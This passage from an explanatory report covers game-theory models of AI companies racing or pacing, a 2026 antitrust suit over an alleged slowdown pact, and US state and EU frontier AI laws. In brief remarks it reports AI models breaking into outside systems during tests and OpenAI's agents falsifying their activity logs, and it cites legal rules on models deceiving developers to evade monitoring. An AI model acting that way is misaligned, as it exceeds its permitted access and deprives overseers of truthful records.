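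Suppose the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. If two level companies race forever, their profits grow at α − β a year until a disaster ends them. For every dollar of annual profit today, racing is worth

*R* = 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

If both companies pace, their profits grow more slowly but there is no danger, so pacing is worth

*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

*P* is at least as large as *R* when

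λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. They are better off slowing down together when the hazard they avoid is at least that large.

For example, with invented values of *r* = 0.10, α = 0.08, β = 0.03 and *g* = 0.6, the companies give up growth of 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02 a year. Pacing is then worth more than racing at any hazard above 0.02.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
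|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 0.025 | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing |

The two values show only which outcome the companies would prefer, and in the prisoner's dilemma a shared preference for an outcome was not enough to produce it. Pacing lasts only if neither company can gain by speeding up alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. In this model, each company sees the other's speed immediately and can respond by racing. At a hazard of 0.05, a company that starts a race therefore lowers its own value from 14.3 to 10.

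At a hazard of 0.025, both companies would rather pace, but they can still get stuck racing. If they are level and only one slows down, the other pulls ahead and the danger remains. A leader that slows down alone removes the danger only until its rival catches up. Even if the rival never caught up, the leader's position would be worth 12.2, less than the 13.3 it gets from racing.

A company that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 0.032 in the example. If the hazard is higher than that, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so a race between the two cannot last.

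Between 0.02 and 0.032, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, which is not true in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally to describing the AI race as one. In this middle range, a voluntary pledge can be useful even without a penalty. Each company can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other stops. Each then has a reason to keep its word, and the threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium.

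### When the companies would slow down too late

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because the companies give up less growth while they wait for the research. If *g* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.01, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 0.016.

Companies already above the threshold have a harder choice, because slowing down means pausing until safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.05, two evenly matched companies do better to pause only if safety will catch up within about five and a half years. At 0.025, the limit is about 16 months. If the wait would be longer than that, they race. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if companies make it early.

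The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. At a hazard of 0.01 they race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is almost 10%. The public might reasonably want them to slow down at that level, but the companies would have no commercial reason to. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society.

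### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A real developer can work on a model for months before its rivals learn how capable it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A company can then break an agreement and race for the whole delay while its rival continues to pace. With a delay of one year and *g* at 0.6, the company that broke the agreement builds a lead of 0.4 units. The rival races once it finds out but can no longer catch up.

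This table applies the paper's formula to two invented cases. In both cases, α − β is 0.05, so the companies' gain from advancing together is the same. In the second case, each company gains much more from being ahead and loses much more from being behind.

| | Longest delay at a hazard of 0.025 | Longest delay at a hazard of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rivalry (α = 0.08, β = 0.03) | 7.5 years | No limit |
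| Fierce rivalry (α = 0.80, β = 0.75) | Just under 3 months | 15 months |

The case with fierce competition is probably closer to the AI industry, where a lead of a few months can be very valuable. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February 2026 and announced it in April. A delay of that length would leave little margin in the lower-hazard case.

This conflicts with prudent deployment. A developer that holds back a model to test it also keeps rivals from seeing what the model can do, which gives them more reason to suspect it is racing in secret. Developers can avoid this by disclosing their internal models' capabilities before release. The paper suggests using embedded evaluators such as METR to do this, but an evaluator shortens the delay only if its findings reach the other companies.

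In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. But these teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. When companies can respond, being able to see each other's progress helps sustain an agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model shows that better information does not always help. In that model, a company that stops developing can never start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, a company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, so each prefers to stop second. If each thinks the other is probably a company that never stops, both race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and neither wants to go first. Stopping first becomes safe again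 only when detection is faster still. Real pauses are less risky for the company that goes first, since it can resume work if nobody follows.

### Three companies and one prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a shorter and more dangerous period. It begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three companies each choose once how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company reaches each level of capability better prepared.

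The three companies are competing for commercial leadership, and arriving first helps but does not guarantee victory. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with about 33% if all three are level. The companies also put each other at risk, because a catastrophe at any one ruins all three. Each considers only the danger to its own business, so it ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

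To see how strong these two forces are, consider a company that finishes a month earlier. It gains 0.25% by receiving its earnings sooner and 2.5% through a better chance of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. It counts only a third of the danger it adds. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25 percentage points. In general this minimum is

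*N* × *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of a month's head start and π the prize's share of everything the companies could win or keep. Gan sets these at 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5.

Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together. No company's chance of winning changes and the total hazard counts, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces that hazard by as little as 0.25 percentage points, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing company would need to justify the delay.

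| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule amounts to a near halt. Companies still finish because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 2,900-fold in 69 months. The rule would also maximize the companies' total earnings. A government might choose a different pace because it would have to consider consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

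The last row may be the most relevant to policy, since fear of foreign competitors could make a four-year delay impossible. A one-year delay still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Whether the contest for the prize or the hazard externality matters more depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first closes 61%, leaving 39% for the contest. The contest accounts for 65% on average across the two orders. The two forces reinforce each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risks for the same prize.

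### What one careful company can achieve

If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule and the other two remain free to choose, those two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

A fall of 18 percentage points would still be well worth having. But no company competing for the prize would choose to be this careful on its own, because under Gan's formulas it would finish about four years after its rivals and its chance of winning would drop from one in three to about 1%.

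Even if all three companies in this model pledge to follow the common pace, each still has a reason to break the pledge, because it can improve its chances by going faster.

### Why more safety work does not slow the race

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own speed, so in Gan's model the prize for arriving early is as attractive as before and the companies keep racing. Making the Accord's controls and audits compulsory would not change this.

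Audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. The drop would be larger, but companies respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%.

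Gan's model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. Once its companies spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability, they have nothing left for customers. They can do this because they care only about their value at the end of the period. Real developers need revenue to pay for computing power, and their investors would object if sales stopped.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes dealing with this by limiting speed as well. It suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish most of the safety work, which would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety, since rivals could copy that research.

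### If every company published its findings

In Gan's model, complete openness slows the race as much as a common rule does. If each company immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, all three advance together, and speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. Because one company's research brings every company's arrival forward and raises the danger they all share, each company has to weigh the whole danger against the benefit of finishing sooner.

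This is a useful result about incentives, but a poor guide to policy for now. Publishing after a delay gives a company a head start, and any research it keeps secret brings back part of the race. The economic model also leaves out the possibility that foreign competitors could use the findings. The catastrophe in the model is a failure to control AI, so the model does not include the danger that criminals could use what companies publish. That danger was the main reason to restrict access to Mythos Preview, an AI model with strong hacking abilities.

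Openness about safety spending would not have the same effect, because rivals would learn how much computing power a company devotes to safety but would not gain discoveries they could use to catch up.

### How far to trust the figures

The model calculates the 69 months from assumed inputs, including the 18 months under racing. Gan took that figure, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend an assumed 50% of their computing power on capability.

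| What changes | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 6% |
| The danger at full speed is 25% | 25% | 4% |
| A head start matters half as much | 49% | 6% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 81% | 6% |
| Two companies compete | 53% | 6% |
| Four or five companies compete | 81% | 6% |

The common rule keeps the risk low in every row, while the risk under racing varies widely. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. Gan's explanation of the race is less stable. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk in the main case, but 44% when the danger at full speed is 25%.

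The model does not fit a period at full speed shorter than about 13 months or a danger below about 12%, because in either case no value of a head start would make racing companies choose to spend 50% on capability. They might still race, but at a different speed.

The most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows over time. Without that growth, a slower company would only spend more months exposed to danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes a similar assumption, that its threshold rises whatever the companies do. Neither model therefore justifies a slowdown in which safety research also stops.

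### Why the models disagree about self-restraint

The level of danger does not explain the disagreement. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. In the two-company model, with *g* at 0.6 and a constant hazard, a race that dangerous could last only if α were at least 2.3, meaning a year of a company's own progress would multiply its profit by about ten or more.

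One reason for the disagreement is that the companies in Gan's model choose their speed only once. They cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise, so a company always gains by breaking one. In the two-company model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if companies could observe each other's leads and respond. The two-company model is more realistic in this respect, since developers follow one another's releases closely and change their plans. But its basic version assumes that companies see everything immediately, which real developers do not.

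The models also differ on whose work is dangerous. In the two-company model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a leader that slows down removes all the danger until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, every company adds to the danger, so however careful one is, the other two remain dangerous. The accidents of 2026 fit Gan's assumption better, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models broke into outside systems during tests.

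A third model gives more hope that one company could slow the race by acting alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Like Gan, they find that more competitors make the race more dangerous. They also find that companies may keep racing even when they expect to lose by achieving AGI, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. But if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

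In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan's main example is exactly at this threshold, so a small slowdown has almost no effect on rivals, although a large one does make them slow down too. Nobody knows whether the prize in the real industry is above or below the threshold.

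All the models assume that rivals know a company has slowed down. Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026 was a poor test of them because the company disclosed it only after most of the work had resumed. The delay it announced in November is a better test because rivals learned of it before training of the new AI model was due to begin and had time to respond.

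## Competition law: the suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI

In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, although the economic models assume companies are free to arrange a joint slowdown. In Buist v. Anthropic, a lawsuit dated 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) of making such an agreement.

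### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between two or more parties. A company that decides by itself to stop training a model does not violate section 1, even if its customers lose out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 therefore did not violate it if each company made its own decision.

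An informal, unwritten understanding between two executives can count as an agreement. Similar behaviour alone does not, because companies in the same market often copy each other or react to the same events. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a case can go ahead only if the plaintiffs allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, and condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is one of these. Another is an agreement to limit output, which can cover developing a product as well as selling it, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

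Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented companies from the pausing example, each plan to launch a better model in March. If they agree to wait until September, customers go without the better models for six months, and neither company risks losing customers to the other by waiting. The effect on customers is the same whether the companies wanted to protect the public or their profits. If Alder instead warns Birch about a jailbreak, both can still launch in March and compete as hard as before.

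The companies could argue that they were acting for safety, but Felstead doubts that this defense would succeed even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition produces better results.

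AI companies would have a somewhat better argument than the engineers, because a pause after a failed test would cover only models similar to the one that failed, while the engineers' ban covered every project. The worst risks from AI also fall largely on people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, but companies can't rely on it.

### Why a reliable pause is legally riskier

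Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also establish an agreement between competitors. A contract with penalties for cheating, for example, would make a pause more reliable, but it would also give a plaintiff written proof of the agreement and its terms.

In Fudenberg and Koh's two-company model, the companies can pace themselves without a contract because each sees the other's speed and responds to it. If real companies did this without any understanding between them, a plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement. But somebody would probably have to suggest it first. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A statement like this can build trust, but a plaintiff can also describe it as an offer to coordinate.

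### Who sued and what they rely on

The plaintiffs are subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services. They sued in federal court in northern California and are asking for a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

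The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The plaintiffs argue that they don't need any, because the companies made their agreement in public.

| Date in 2026 | Public statement | How the plaintiffs interpret it |
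|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes that developers slow down, and asks the government to permit some safety talks | An offer |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis express support | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law | The companies knew the legal risk and went ahead |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

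The plaintiffs allege that the coordination began months before these statements (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). Lehane's remark supports a start several weeks before them.

The plaintiffs claim that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, their loss would be $60 million, and treble damages would bring the award to $180 million. Even a loss of $1 a month would be hard to prove. An expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and the companies would reply that subscribers also benefit from safer models.

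### What the statements prove

The four companies had not commented when CBS News published *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They could argue that they never made an agreement. The plaintiffs can show that the heads of four rival companies supported the same idea on the same day, but they have yet to show that any of them promised the others to delay a particular model or keep to a particular speed.

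In his essay, Amodei asked for government permission to hold such talks. The plaintiffs use this to show that he knew the talks could be legally risky, but it may also mean that he hadn't reached an agreement yet. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", expresses an opinion and doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything.

Lehane's remark is better evidence because it describes companies working together. However, it does not mention SpaceXAI, and companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The three companies he named were planning a standards body that month, which they could create without slowing anyone down. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, records of that planning may show whether the companies also discussed release dates.

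Later events do not settle the question either. OpenAI paused some training in late September and shelved a model, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. The plaintiffs could argue that the two companies were carrying out the agreement, but each gave its own reasons. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing new models.

Anthropic's stock-market filing is some evidence against an existing pact. As thezvi read it, Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone, and a company that already had an agreement would have little reason to write this. But Anthropic filed the document five weeks after the lawsuit began, and its lawyers would have chosen the wording carefully.

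### The dispute is about who decides

The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves that competition has become too dangerous. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warns that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs have no objection to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

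This is a reasonable concern, since the public has no say in an agreement between four companies. But a victory for the plaintiffs would not give it one, because each company would go back to choosing its own speed under the competitive pressure that led Amodei to propose coordination. Only a legislature or a regulator could make a public decision, and President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

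### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case

SpaceXAI asked the court to separate the claims against it from the rest and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. Companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, together with a ban on group claims. This can end a case in practice, because almost nobody would start a separate proceeding over the $6 each subscriber lost in the example above, or $18 after tripling.

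The plaintiffs opposed the request on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). A judge then refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to a 16 November report, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). This is the latest known ruling. SpaceXAI has to stay in the case with the other three companies for now, but the refusal is not in itself a ruling on arbitration, and it has no bearing on whether the companies agreed to slow down.

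A ruling in another case in the same court may help the plaintiffs avoid arbitration. Devin Rose complained that his subscription to SuperGrok, the paid version of xAI's chatbot, renewed automatically and was hard to cancel. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), a judge refused on 22 October to send his claims to arbitration because Grok's sign-up page had not made the terms of service conspicuous enough. Grok users in the Buist case could make the same argument if they signed up through a similar page. Plaintiffs who used only other chatbots may never have accepted SpaceXAI's terms.

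### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let Alder and Birch discuss whether a model was too dangerous to release, but it would not clearly let them agree to hold it back, which is what matters for pacing.

A government agency can promise not to sue, but it cannot create an exemption from the Sherman Act, because only Congress can change the law. Even if the Justice Department had issued Amodei's waiver in September, the four subscribers could still have sued.

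Current and former officials quoted in a legal commentary on Mondaq have mostly doubted that AI companies need special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a suspicion of regulatory capture similar to Sacks's. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products and that AI is not exempt from them.

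Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for companies to coordinate on safety, and he offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, and that companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

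These officials are probably right about most safety work, such as joint testing or warnings about attacks, but their statements do less to answer Amodei's concern about speed. A developer can make its own products safer without talking to anyone, but it cannot stop a rival from releasing something dangerous. Kanter's argument is therefore convincing for faults in a single product but less so for a race between companies. Ferguson's suspicion is still a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies' market shares.

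### What official guidance can and cannot do

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to break competition law by exchanging technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it. The agencies did not extend this reassurance to information about prices, costs, customers or business plans. Congress went further in 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from the competition laws.

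The 2014 statement is a useful guide to sharing jailbreaks because a jailbreak is much like the signature of a malicious program. It is less helpful when a developer wants to warn others that its unreleased model can break into computer networks. The warning may protect people, but competitors also learn from it what the company will soon be able to sell. As the commentary on Mondaq notes, the statement does not necessarily resolve questions about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

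Companies that want a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe their plan in writing and supply the relevant documents. The department then replies with a letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The cross-testing contract that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly almost signed would suit this process because its terms would have been easy to set out. A general intention to control the pace of frontier AI development would be much harder to review.

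The letter would protect the companies only in part. It covers planned conduct, so it could not settle a dispute about what they did in September. The department can change its position, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue anyway. Judges may find official guidance persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Felstead's proposals

Uncertainty about competition law can discourage companies from cooperating even in ways a court would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have avoided unreleased models partly because they feared regulators, though neither company gave this as a reason.

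He proposes that the two agencies update their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and add safe harbours for AI safety research, which would describe in advance the conduct that the authorities treat as acceptable. The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be willing to support new guidance even though he distrusts an exemption. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

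Another proposal concerns the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that lose pay only actual damages. In the example with 10 million subscribers, they would owe $60 million instead of $180 million. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

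This would fit a pause after a failed test fairly well, but it would fit pacing less well because a general slowdown has no single trigger and may last for years. Congress could also pass an exemption for sharing information about AI dangers, like the one for cyberattacks. That would protect developers who warn each other but would not let them agree on what to do next.

### Which kinds of coordination are riskiest

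*Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (Legal 500, in Spanish, 2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and threat sharing lawful, but sees the rule of reason as a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. Felstead's articles and the commentary on Mondaq make much the same distinction. The table orders the main forms of coordination on this basis, though the details of an agreement can change its position.

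| Form of coordination | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning others about a jailbreak or an attack | Low | Each company still decides what to sell and when |
| Sharing test methods, or testing each other's public models | Low | Better tests can improve everyone's products |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Each company learns what its rival may launch next |
| Agreeing on common safety standards | Moderate | Standards can affect product design and shut out competitors |
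| Hiring one auditor whose findings pause every company | Fairly high | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
| Agreeing to pause together or fixing release dates | Highest | A court may treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright |

Felstead also quotes a European Union view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. The 2025 tests fit that description because OpenAI and Anthropic had each developed tests that the other lacked.

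The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning belongs in the middle of the table. It would be easier to defend if smaller developers could join and help write the standards. If the three companies wrote standards that only they could afford to meet, competitors could complain that the body existed to keep them out.

Embedded evaluators raise a similar problem. An evaluator who publicly reports that a company has kept its safety commitments reveals little that rivals could use. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators to show rivals how capable unreleased models are. This would make pacing easier to sustain, but it would also give rivals the kind of information that the 2014 statement did not cover.

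Companies can reduce their legal risk by sharing only what a safety problem requires and recording that each made its own decision. Alder can tell Birch how a jailbreak works without revealing when it will launch the repaired model. Birch can then decide for itself whether to delay, so Alder cannot rely on Birch to wait.

The White House Accord, which all four defendants signed, does not solve this problem. It gave them no immunity, and because it is voluntary, a company could not defend a joint slowdown by claiming that the government ordered it.

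A law that required developers to stop at a specified capability threshold would remove most of the competition-law difficulty, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

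## Laws that bind developers: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

A legislature can order developers to hold back even where competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so among themselves. No legislature has yet ordered frontier developers to slow down, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed binding rules on how developers manage the worst risks from their models. The American laws mostly hold each company to its own safety framework.

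### How a law can enforce a company's own promise

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. A company that ignores a voluntary framework risks little more than its reputation, but under SB 53 the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation.

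Suppose Alder, one of the invented companies from the pausing example, promises in its framework that before releasing any new model, it will have outside experts test whether the model could help with biological weapons. If Alder skips the test, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general only has to show that Alder promised the test and didn't do it, which is much easier than proving that the model was dangerous.

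The company still decides what to promise, because SB 53 sets no thresholds. A vague framework is harder to break than a strict one, so Alder has a reason to keep its promises modest. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause, and the publication requirement would not have prevented this. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it wrote to comply with California law, so a court might not enforce the policy's promises.

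Another clause partly closes that gap by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever those statements appear. A company could therefore face a penalty for claiming to have done a safety test it had skipped. The clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

### Who has to comply, and with what

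California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template.

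The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

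The EU's AI Act (2024) places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
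| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the regulator can test models |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes the main fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
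| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

In all three states, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments in the report and explain how much outsiders were involved. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after opening the model to the public. These laws would settle much of the dispute over whether that release counted as deployment, because they define deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose of the access is to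 develop or evaluate the model.

### Which dangers count

The state laws cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hundred separate attacks that each did $15 million in damage would not qualify, even though the total would be $1.5 billion.

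The reporting duty is also narrow. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers does not automatically cause one. July's break-in at Hugging Face did little economic harm, and that damage alone would not have qualified. But a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had falsified their activity logs, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report them to California. The company could still dispute whether the risk was materially higher.

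A developer that discovered such an incident on 1 March would have until 16 March to report it in California, but only until 4 March in New York or Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The public will learn much less, because the states keep incident reports confidential and publish anonymised yearly summaries. These start in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and information that could help attackers, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell which developers are careless.

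California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if those employees report a serious danger or a breach of the law. In California, those employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal costs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers.

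### The Illinois audit

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an outside auditor to check a developer's compliance every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the audit's results. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the work to take place on its premises and forbid note-taking.

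The audit report must list each material departure from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. Under the White House Accord, a company can keep a bad audit private. Illinois would require it to publish the main findings, though it could redact trade secrets and security details. The Illinois law guarantees only a redacted copy, even to the attorney general.

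The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The audit checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law's other requirements, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The audit would be most useful where the framework contains specific promises, such as a test before every release.

### What the European Commission can do

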